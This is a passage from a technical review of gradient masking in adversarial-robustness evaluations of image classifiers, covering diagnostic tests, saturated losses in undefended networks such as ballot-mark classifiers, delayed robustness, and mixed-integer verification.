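One network that Gomes tested passes several checks. Its only unusual feature was gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates during training. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10, including under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs at random nearby points.

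| Attack | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 | Unlimited radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.0% | 39.0% | not run |
| SPSA | 41.0% | 29.0% | not run |
| PGD | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | not run | not run |

PGD beat both the one-step and black-box attacks, a larger radius lowered accuracy, and an unlimited radius lowered it to zero. PGD still overestimated the network's robust accuracy by 11.5 percentage points.

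Carlini and colleagues described their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that their five signs might not cover every case. Several later papers still treated the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) offers Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. According to its inventors, it shows none of the five signs.

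Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a network on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 4/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with noise added to its weights. When they averaged the gradient over 25 runs at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had therefore made the network less robust, although it raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 78.12% to 82.02%. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but concede that even this may not catch every case.

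### Checking the gradient directly

An evaluator can also inspect the gradient before running any attack. The simplest check is to count the entries that are exactly zero on correctly classified images. If every entry is zero, a gradient attack's failure provides no evidence about robustness. A few zeros may be harmless, because some pixels may not affect the logits.

A gradient without zeros can still point the wrong way if the loss is saturated. To detect this, the evaluator can compare the computed gradient with finite differences, which measure how the output changes when one pixel changes slightly:

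$$\frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $h$ is a small number, and $e_i$ changes only pixel $i$. The margin is better than the loss for this check because if the loss rounds to zero at both points, its finite difference is also zero and matches the useless gradient.

Suppose the margin is 50 in the earlier example, where a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the other logit at a rate of 1. With $h = 0.001$, the margin goes from 49.998 to 50.002, a slope of 2. A larger margin means a smaller loss, so the loss gradient should be negative for this pixel. The computed entry is about $+1.9 \times 10^{-22}$, so we can detect the rounding error from its sign.

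If $h$ is too small, rounding error dominates the difference, and if it is too large, the two points may lie on different pieces of the network. Checking every value in a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 evaluations, so checking a random sample of pixels is more practical.

Agreement between the gradient and a finite difference shows that the software computed the gradient correctly, but not that the gradient is useful. In the one-pixel network with an inactive ReLU, both are zero at $x = 0.5$ if $h = 0.01$. With $h = 0.1$, the finite difference is $-7.5$, because one of the points used to compute it is an adversarial example. Some gradient-free attacks also use finite differences. ZOO estimates the gradient this way and follows it, though Carlini and colleagues note that it can fail when the loss surface is irregular.

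### Indicators of Attack Failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates many of these checks with six indicators, each of which applies to a single image.

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The whole gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points very close to the image differs from the loss at the image by at least 10% on average |
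| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation works on a substitute model but not on the real one |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited radius |

Most of the indicators suggest a specific fix. Unavailable gradients call for BPDA or a loss that avoids the softmax, unstable predictions call for averaging, and incomplete optimisation calls for more steps or a different step size.

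Silent success is a programming error that raises measured robust accuracy even when the gradients are good. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

They repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, and every evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Two sound evaluations, of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, triggered none. The table shows four of the seven defences.

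| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 48% | 0% |
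| Deep Neural Rejection, which detects attacks | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 75% | 3% |

A masked model can easily pass some of the indicators. The attack could not change the distilled network's loss. Its predictions therefore looked stable because the loss did not vary near the image, and the attack looked complete because the loss did not improve during the last ten steps.

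The unconstrained attack indicator can also flag an evaluation whose reported accuracy is roughly correct. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models, and for each model the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images they checked. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But when Gomes ran ordinary PGD with an unlimited radius on models from three of the same papers, the accuracy of all three fell to 0%. This suggests that the failures came from how Auto-PGD behaves at a very large radius. At a radius of 8/255, these three models kept between 54.5% and 57.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in Gomes's tests, close to the 55% to 59% that Pintor and colleagues measured under the better Auto-PGD attack.

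If no indicator is triggered, the evaluation is free of six known problems. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find bugs but can't prove that none remain. The gradient-clipping network, for example, would not trigger the unconstrained attack indicator under PGD, because PGD with an unlimited radius succeeded on every image.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the original attack on it. If the attack fails, the reason can't be that no adversarial example exists.

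Their binarization test keeps every layer of the network except the last. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Sample 999 random points inside the $\epsilon$-ball and one point at a corner of the ball, where every pixel has changed by the full $\epsilon$.
2. Run all these points and the original image through the retained layers.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner points and one for the corner point. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
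4. Move the boundary between the classes very close to the corner point, so that few other points count as adversarial.
5. Run the attack and record whether it finds any point in the second class.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so its logits cover the same range as the original ones. Without this step, an attack that fails because of large logits might pass the test.

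*Vanishing Gradients and the Overestimation of Adversarial Robustness* compares the attack's score on the test with the success rate of random search. If random search also succeeds on most images, the test is too easy to reveal much about the attack. If the boundary lies too close to the corner point, the test may be harder than attacking the original network, and a good attack may fail. The paper recommends starting with a hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. The attack fails the test if no version allows this or if random search does about as well.

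Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, and the test detected 11 of the flaws. The lowest test score they describe was 0.04, for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues (2021) that nobody had yet broken. Its evaluation code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the attack from 20 steps to 75 raised the score to 1.0. The defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

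Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example passes the detector, and the attack must find one that also passes. In the inverted version, the attack must find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may succeed in one version by luck but should not succeed in both. For a detector by Yang and colleagues (2020), the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

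Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so it can miss some flaws. In one, the attack used the model's predicted class instead of the correct class, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. This error has no effect in the test because the altered model always classifies the original image correctly, which makes the two classes the same.

The other was the evaluation of Feature Scatter, a defense whose published accuracy AutoAttack lowered sharply. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the altered models, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of inner points to 9,999. Passing the test was therefore inconclusive, and the evaluator could have known this from the random search alone.

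A low score proves that the attack misses adversarial examples in a network that shares almost all its layers with the original. This is strong evidence against the evaluation, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. A low-scoring attack can still be useful, since four of the improved attacks broke their defences despite scoring below 0.95. A high score proves only that the attack can find the planted examples.

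This kind of test would suit *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), a defence that places a random ensemble of small filters in front of a frozen classifier. The filters are trained so that their gradients point in different directions, to make the gradients hard to combine. Guesmi and Shafique argue that the defence avoids false robustness because every part is differentiable, but Boytsov and colleagues' front ends were also differentiable and still masked the gradients.

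The theory behind DRIFT bounds how well a perturbation made with one filter's gradient works on the other filters, but it doesn't rule out a perturbation that works on all of them. Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT holds up well against attacks that use BPDA and averaged gradients. Planting an example that works on every filter would show whether those attacks can find it.

### Measuring the degree of masking

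Most of these tests give a yes-or-no result for each image or model. Gomes proposed measures that vary by degree, and two of them worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other is PGD collinearity, the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at consecutive steps. A low value on either suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the loss changes nearby.

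The table compares these measures with the amount by which FGSM and PGD overestimated robust accuracy at 8/255, taking AutoAttack as the reference.

| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | FGSM's overestimate (points) | PGD's overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 32.5 | 28.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 37.0 | 34.5 |
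| Gradient clipping | 0.12 | 0.06 | 54.0 | 11.5 |
| FGSM-trained, failed run | 0.07 | 0.06 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 43.0 | 0.0 |

The measures mostly track FGSM's error rather than PGD's. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation have middling values, although PGD's errors are largest on them. An ordinary network with no defence has the lowest values, and PGD breaks it completely. A low value is therefore a good reason to distrust a one-step attack, but it is little evidence about whether PGD can be trusted. Gomes adds that the values depend on the network's design, so the evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison.

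A high FGSM–PGD similarity can also be misleading, because the measure uses PGD's perturbation as a stand-in for the best one. In Ma and colleagues' one-input classifier, the similarity is a perfect 1, yet FGSM and PGD both fail because they move the input right while the adversarial example lies to the left.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, studied what can be learned about robustness from the path of a PGD attack. Using Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, Durgule trained one version of a small network normally and two adversarially, at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, Durgule then recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images.

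Durgule concludes that the loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, but the comparison doesn't support this because it uses losses and accuracies from attacks with different radii. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses after the last step, 0.39 and 0.44, in attacks at a radius of 0.1. Their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% were measured at a radius of 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar losses.

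The results on gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was slightly more accurate under the same attack, so low similarity doesn't always go with low measured robustness. Durgule did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so the low similarity could still be a sign of masking.

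Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks most clearly. This is nearly the same measurement as robust accuracy, since an image counts as robust if it is never misclassified during the attack. The step count can show that an attack needs more steps, but a masked network would also have many images that are never misclassified.

### Why CLEVER has the same weakness

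The CLEVER score was meant to avoid dependence on any particular attack. It estimates the smallest harmful perturbation from how quickly the margin can change. If $L$ is the greatest rate at which the margin can fall within a distance $R$ of the image, the attacker must move at least $m(x)/L$ to bring it to zero. The score is

$$\min\left(\frac{m(x)}{L}, R\right).$$

With a margin of 4 and a true $L$ of 20, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the prediction. But CLEVER has to estimate $L$ from the largest gradients in its random samples. If the estimate is 5 instead of 20, the score becomes 0.8, four times too high. If every sampled gradient is zero, the score rises to its maximum, $R$.

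Goodfellow showed how to cause this failure with a staircase function that rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. An ordinary image has 256 levels, so the rounding hardly changes what the network can do. But the staircase is flat between jumps, and random samples almost never land on a jump. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the function continuous, as CLEVER's theory requires, and the ramps can be narrow enough to make a sample arbitrarily unlikely to land on one. Saturated sigmoids can have the same effect by accident, and the user would see a high score with no warning.

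CLEVER's inventors, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They point out that the score uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and that random sampling can escape a small region of bad gradients. They intended CLEVER for designers who know the whole model and can therefore use BPDA to get past a staircase.

They tested this on a large ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that block gradients. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing. With BPDA, it was 0.262 when they reduced the number of colour levels and 0.278 when they used JPEG compression, so the preprocessing didn't make the network look more robust.

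The reply covers a component that the designer knows about and can replace, but not saturated sigmoids inside the network, which can make the logits' own gradients zero. Weng and colleagues also treat Goodfellow's objection as being about black-box attacks that use finite differences, but the staircase's derivative is zero even when software computes it exactly. They claim that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but it has no way to detect that failure. A high score is therefore no better evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack.

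## Does this happen in networks that nobody tried to defend?

Ordinary training can also leave a gradient attack without a usable gradient. In an early example, Lee and Chandrakasan's small CIFAR-10 network had no defence, yet FGSM failed on many images because their loss was almost zero. The effect is much stronger when the task is so easy that a network fits all its training images in a few passes through the data.

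### Classifiers that read ballot marks

Most voters in the United States fill in small ovals, called bubbles, on a paper ballot, and a scanner detects whether each bubble is blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood and colleagues studied the risks of using a machine-learning classifier for this task. Their attacker controls ballot printing and prints bubbles that look empty to the voter but that the model classifies as marked. White-box access is realistic because voluntary federal guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, no real scanner uses the models they tested.

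Their easier greyscale training set has 42,679 images of 40 by 50 pixels, of which 35,429 show blank bubbles and 7,250 show filled ones. The harder set adds 423,703 artificial images, called swatches, which lie close to the border between a mark and a blank. They trained six classifiers on each set:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which makes its decision from a single weighted sum of the pixels
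- three convolutional networks, namely a three-layer one called SimpleCNN, ResNet-20 and VGG-16
- two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins, which process an image as a sequence of patches

After training on the easier set, all six classified at least 99.98% of the held-out bubbles correctly.

They then ran 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031 on three of the classifiers, using 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. They counted a gradient as zero only if its largest entry was exactly zero. The table shows how many images had a zero gradient at the first step.

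| Classifier | Training set | Marked bubbles (of 500) | Blank bubbles (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Easier | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Easier | 500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Easier | 500 | 500 |
| SVM | Harder | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Harder | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Harder | 23 | 156 |

Wherever all 500 images had a zero gradient, the average computed probabilities were 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. On blank bubbles, the SimpleCNN trained on the easier set gave the wrong class an average probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-21}$, which is enough to keep the gradient from vanishing. The correct class's contribution to the gradient must still have rounded to zero.

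To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through ResNet-20's last layer by hand for two similar-looking swatches. For the first swatch, the logits were 49.218 and $-48.582$, a margin of 97.8. Their exponentials are about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ and $8.0 \times 10^{-22}$, so in 32-bit arithmetic their sum equals the larger one, and the correct class's probability is exactly 1. The other probability should be $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$, but it came out as zero, which made the whole gradient zero. For the second swatch, the logits were 18.516 and $-18.059$, the smaller probability was $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, and the gradient was not zero.

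The first margin is between 87 and 103, a range in which underflow depends on the hardware, so the same swatch might have had a nonzero gradient on another machine.

Mahmood and colleagues also blame TF32, a shortened number format that Nvidia chips use to speed up convolutions. It keeps 10 bits after the leading digit, while the ordinary 32-bit format keeps 23. This makes the logits less exact, but TF32 has the same range of exponents, so small numbers don't underflow sooner. The worked example needs only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so TF32 is at most a contributing factor.

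### The ballot classifiers under a better loss

Mahmood and colleagues adapted the DLR loss to two classes by keeping only its numerator, which is the margin loss. They ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then with this loss on 1,000 correctly classified bubbles. The table gives the accuracy of the three convolutional networks.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
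|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, easier | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Margin | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, harder | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, easier | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| | Margin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
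| | Margin | 100% | 82.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Margin | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

A radius of 255/255 places no limit on the attacker, so every accuracy in the last column should be zero, but none of them is with cross-entropy. The two losses gave nearly the same results for the SVM and the transformers. The main exception was Twins trained on the harder set, which kept 24.3% accuracy at 4/255 with cross-entropy and 1.1% with the margin loss.

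The ResNet-20 trained on the easier set had a zero gradient on every image, but its measured accuracy at 8/255 was the same with either loss, so it may really be robust at that radius. The ResNet-20 trained on the harder set had far fewer zero gradients but the largest error at small radii. At 8/255, which Mahmood and colleagues consider imperceptible on a screen, cross-entropy overestimated this network's robust accuracy by at least 30 percentage points.

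Ordinary PGD left this network with 16.6% accuracy at every radius from 4/255 to 255/255. In the earlier count, 179 of 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step, which is close to the share still classified correctly after the attack. PGD probably never changed those images. Auto-PGD became less effective as the radius grew, perhaps because its first step is twice the radius and can move an image into a more saturated region.

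Even a small overestimate could matter in an election. Suppose candidate A has 41.5% of ballots, candidate B has 39.5%, and 12% of voters leave the race blank. The attacker prints a misleading bubble for B on every ballot, and the classifier reads one in ten of these bubbles as marked. B gains 1.2% of ballots from voters who left the race blank. If 30% of the A voters whose ballots now show two marks submit them anyway, A loses about 1.2%, and B wins by roughly half a point despite the classifier's robust accuracy of 90%.

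But printing and scanning removed much of the perturbation. At 16/255, the ResNet-20 trained on the harder set misread every attacked blank bubble in digital form but read 96.2% of them correctly after printing, scanning and noise removal. The SVM still misread all of them.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence. Lee and Chandrakasan had described the same kind of failure five years earlier, but the ballot networks are a more extreme case.

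### Why an easy task saturates the loss

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, measured how much of training goes into enlarging the logits once a network has fitted its training examples. They studied small networks learning tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the weight updates lined up closely with the direction that only scales up the logits. This continued until the correct class's entry in the error signal rounded to zero for many training examples, and learning stopped.

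Learning stopped later when Prieto and colleagues computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, and sooner when they used smaller training sets, which a network can memorise more easily. When they replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows more slowly, the networks went on to learn the task without weight decay. These experiments concern the gradient that updates the weights, but an attack's gradient starts from the same error signal, so rounding harms both.

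*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports repeated training spikes at the same threshold, a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, in a small network learning addition modulo 31. Margins can still grow beyond this point, as they did in the ballot networks, because the wrong class's gradient entry remains nonzero and training keeps lowering that class's logit.

Saturation is easier with two classes. When a network is confident, its loss is roughly the sum of $e^{-(z_y - z_i)}$ over the wrong classes, so the wrong class with the largest logit contributes the most. The loss rounds to zero only once every wrong logit is far below the correct one, which means nine logits in a ten-class task but only one in a two-class task. Blank and filled bubbles are also so different that a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. The networks trained on the easier set needed only a few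 passes to reach 100% training accuracy, but SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 trained for 20 passes without weight decay, and the remaining passes could do little except enlarge their logits.

SimpleCNN's results support this explanation. After training on the harder set, it had a zero gradient on 498 of 500 marked bubbles but on only one of 500 marked swatches, which are much harder to classify. ResNet-20's results fit the explanation less well. After training on the same set, it had a zero gradient on 304 marked swatches but on only 23 marked bubbles.

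The two ResNet-20s differed in learning rate as well as training data. The one trained on the easier set used a rate of 0.1, 200 times the other's. Both used Adam, a training method whose steps depend more on the learning rate than on the size of the gradient, so a high rate can produce large weights quickly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the saturation came from the easy data rather than the training settings.

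### Masking in kernel machines

Gradient masking without a deliberate defence also occurs outside neural networks. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to each training example. This is slow when there are many examples, so a random feature classifier approximates the similarities with a fixed set of random waves.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD and Auto-PGD with SPSA, the gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from nearby outputs. SPSA was the weaker attack for most of the models, as expected. On a set of clothing images at a radius of 8/255, for instance, a kernel machine with the Laplacian similarity function kept 78.63% accuracy under SPSA and 66.33% under PGD. The order reversed only for random feature classifiers that approximate the Laplacian function, so accuracy under PGD overstated the robustness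 of those classifiers.

Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the waves' frequencies, which come from a distribution that often produces very large values. A wave with a frequency of 10,000 changes direction about every 0.0003 units, so a PGD step of 1/255 crosses roughly a dozen reversals. The gradient is accurate where it is computed but useless a short distance away. SPSA compares points that are further apart, which probably smooths out the fastest waves. Saturation is an unlikely cause, since the masking also appeared in classifiers trained with squared error, which does not keep falling as logits grow.

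The comparison does not rule out masking in the other kernel machines. All the attacks, including SPSA, used the cross-entropy loss. If that loss rounded to zero, SPSA would find no slope either and would fail along with the gradient-based attacks. An attack on the margin would have helped test Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks.

### Networks that seem to become robust late in training

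If long training enlarges the logits, a network could appear to become more robust only because its loss saturates. This possibility matters for a phenomenon called delayed robustness. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training ordinary networks long after their test accuracy had levelled off, and attacked them with PGD along the way. Accuracy under attack was low at first and then rose, although the networks were never trained on adversarial examples.

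The main example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD attacks began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and nearly matched its ordinary accuracy by 200,000. Similar rises also appeared in other image networks and in a small language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text.

They tested radii between 0.03 and 0.20, using ten PGD steps of 0.0156, or 100 steps for MNIST. Ten steps of that size can change a pixel by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of the largest ball. The result would be remarkable even at 0.03, which is close to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept only 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at about that radius.

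Saturation could explain this late rise in the networks trained with cross-entropy, because PGD would lose its gradient on more and more images as the logits grew. Humayun and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks without weight decay, which would have limited the logits.

Humayun and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and computes a linear function within each one. A unit switches on or off at each boundary between regions. The researchers estimated how many boundaries pass close to an image by placing a small frame of points around it and counting the units that are active at some points but not others. They call this count the local complexity.

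In most of their networks, local complexity around the images fell early in training, rose, and then fell again before robustness increased. Exact drawings of two-dimensional slices through the input space showed the boundaries moving away from the training images and gathering near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call this region migration and argue that it makes the network smoother around the images. They don't have a theory of why this migration happens so late. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network and is common in image classifiers, delayed robustness disappeared or arrived much later.

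Robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary, which local complexity does not measure. A linear classifier has no switching boundaries, yet FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model on almost every image.

### Repeating the measurement with AutoAttack

An appendix figure by Humayun and colleagues shows accuracy under AutoAttack rising too. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, tested this across more networks and again found a late rise. They conclude that gradient masking did not cause it. Their version of AutoAttack was much lighter than the standard one, as the table shows.

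| Attack | Fahradyan and colleagues | Standard AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 10 steps, five restarts | 100 steps, one run |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 10 steps, five restarts | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes |
| FAB | 10 steps, five restarts | A search towards each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | 2,000 queries, images only | 5,000 queries |

Even this version should detect a simple case of saturation, because neither the DLR loss nor Square Attack depends on the softmax. The rise on image networks is therefore unlikely to come from a saturated loss alone. But Auto-PGD has few chances to adjust its step size in ten steps, and five runs of that length are not equivalent to one long run.

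The small radii are a bigger limitation. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Fahradyan and colleagues used 0.0025, a twelfth of the smallest radius in the earlier study and less than one brightness level out of 255. Their result shows that the networks become harder to fool with extremely small perturbations, but it doesn't confirm the original claim at radii of 0.03 or above, where PGD may still have overestimated robustness.

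Their MNIST network gives the best evidence against softmax saturation, because they trained it with squared error and attacked it at 0.03. Squared error pulls each output towards a fixed target, so making the outputs larger and larger would raise the loss. If the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, a perfectly fitted image has a margin of 1. An attack that applies a softmax to those outputs gives the correct class a probability of only 23%, so the cross-entropy loss is far from zero.

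The attacks on the language models perturbed the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text. They did not include Square Attack, so all of them relied on gradients. Softmax saturation seems unlikely in Pythia 160M, because the model predicted the next piece of text correctly only 41.21% of the time and so can't have fitted its task almost perfectly. But a gradient can mislead an attack without being zero, and this test could not have detected that.

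Fahradyan and colleagues trace region migration to massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough activation keeps an input away from every switching boundary. To test whether massive activations are linked to robustness, they set the largest activations to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack. The table compares the results with those from zeroing the same number of random activations.

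| Network | Unchanged | Largest removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 39.84% | 21.88% | 38.75% |
| Language model, Shakespeare | 59.38% | 1.95% | 57.30% |
| Pythia 160M | 6.64% | 0.98% | 6.05% |

The largest activations clearly matter, but this experiment can't distinguish robustness from masking. Removing them would also have made the attack more successful if they had been producing misleading gradients. Their removal also damaged the networks, lowering the Shakespeare model's ordinary accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%. Even the intact networks were not very robust, since the attack changed about 60% of the vision transformer's predictions and 93% of Pythia's.

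Region migration could help or hinder a gradient attack, depending on how far the boundaries move. If the whole $\epsilon$-ball lay inside one linear region, the gradient of the margin would be the same everywhere in the ball, and an attack that tried each wrong class could find the worst perturbation exactly. If the boundaries move only a short way, the attack starts in a linear region whose gradient may not lead to the nearest adversarial example. Fahradyan and colleagues measured local complexity in the MNIST network within 0.005 of the image. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.03 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.84, so the measurement covers only a tiny part of the ball.

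A complete verifier could settle the question for this network, which is probably small enough to verify, by comparing copies saved before and after the rise in measured accuracy, using the same images and a radius of 0.03. If the share of images proved robust also rose, delayed robustness would be real in this network. If that share stayed flat, the attacks would be missing adversarial examples. The later copies might also be easier to verify, because a ReLU that can't switch anywhere in the ball acts as a linear function.

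## How does mixed-integer programming find the true answer?

A complete verifier looks for a damaging perturbation without following a slope. It describes the network and every allowed perturbation as constraints, then works out whether anything satisfies them all. Tjeng and colleagues do this with mixed-integer programming (MIP), which minimises or maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers.

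A MIP solver that runs to completion finds the lowest margin in the $\epsilon$-ball. If that margin is negative, the solver also returns an adversarial example.

### The two questions

Suppose an image $x$ has pixels between 0 and 1. A perturbed image $x'$ is allowed if every pixel satisfies

$$\max(0, x_i - \epsilon) \le x'_i \le \min(1, x_i + \epsilon).$$

The *feasibility question* is whether any allowed $x'$ has a negative margin. Anyone can check a "yes" by running the network on the image that the solver returns. A "no" proves that the original image is robust, so answering the question for every test image gives the true robust accuracy.

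With more than two classes, the margin depends on whichever wrong class has the largest logit. Tjeng and colleagues encode this maximum in a single program. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead solve a separate program for each wrong class.

The *minimum-distortion* version turns the radius into a variable, $e$, and makes it as small as possible:

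$$\text{minimise } e \quad \text{subject to} \quad -e \le x'_i - x_i \le e \ \text{ for every pixel, and margin} \le 0.$$

The answer is the smallest radius at which some wrong class ties with the correct one, so every smaller radius is safe. The total change over all pixels can also be written in linear form. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must support quadratic objectives.

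### Linear constraints for a ReLU

Most of a typical image classifier is linear. Convolutions, fully connected layers, average pooling and skip connections all compute weighted sums, and so does batch normalisation after training. The weights are constants in these sums. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that the problem becomes much harder if an adversary can also change the weights, and that current complete verifiers can't solve it.

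The ReLUs are the part that isn't linear. Let $s$ be the input to a ReLU and $y = \max(s, 0)$ its output. Suppose we know that $s$ stays between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for every allowed image, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The encoding adds a variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge s, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le s - l(1-a).$$

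The table shows what happens for each value of $a$.

| Constraint | $a = 0$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y \le u\,a$ | $y \le 0$ | $y \le u$, which has no effect |
| $y \le s - l(1-a)$ | $y \le s - l$, which has no effect | $y \le s$ |
| Combined with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge s$ | $y = 0$ and $s \le 0$ | $y = s$ and $s \ge 0$ |

So $a = 0$ describes an inactive unit and $a = 1$ an active one, and the two cases together reproduce the ReLU exactly. The bounds must hold for every allowed image. If $u$ were too small, the constraints would exclude images the attacker can use, and a proof of robustness could be wrong. Making $u$ too large keeps the proof valid but makes the search harder.

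Max pooling has a similar encoding, with one binary variable for each value that might be the largest. Exactly one of these variables must equal 1. The encoding can leave out any value whose upper bound is below another value's lower bound, because that value can never be the largest.

Sigmoids are curved, so linear constraints can't describe them exactly. This rules out using the method on the saturated sigmoid network that Brendel and Bethge attacked, but not on their saturated ReLU network. The softmax at the end of the ReLU network doesn't matter, because the margin is computed from the logits.

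### A complete example

Take a network with one input and one ReLU, whose margin is

$$m(x) = 1 - 4\max(0,\, x - 0.6).$$

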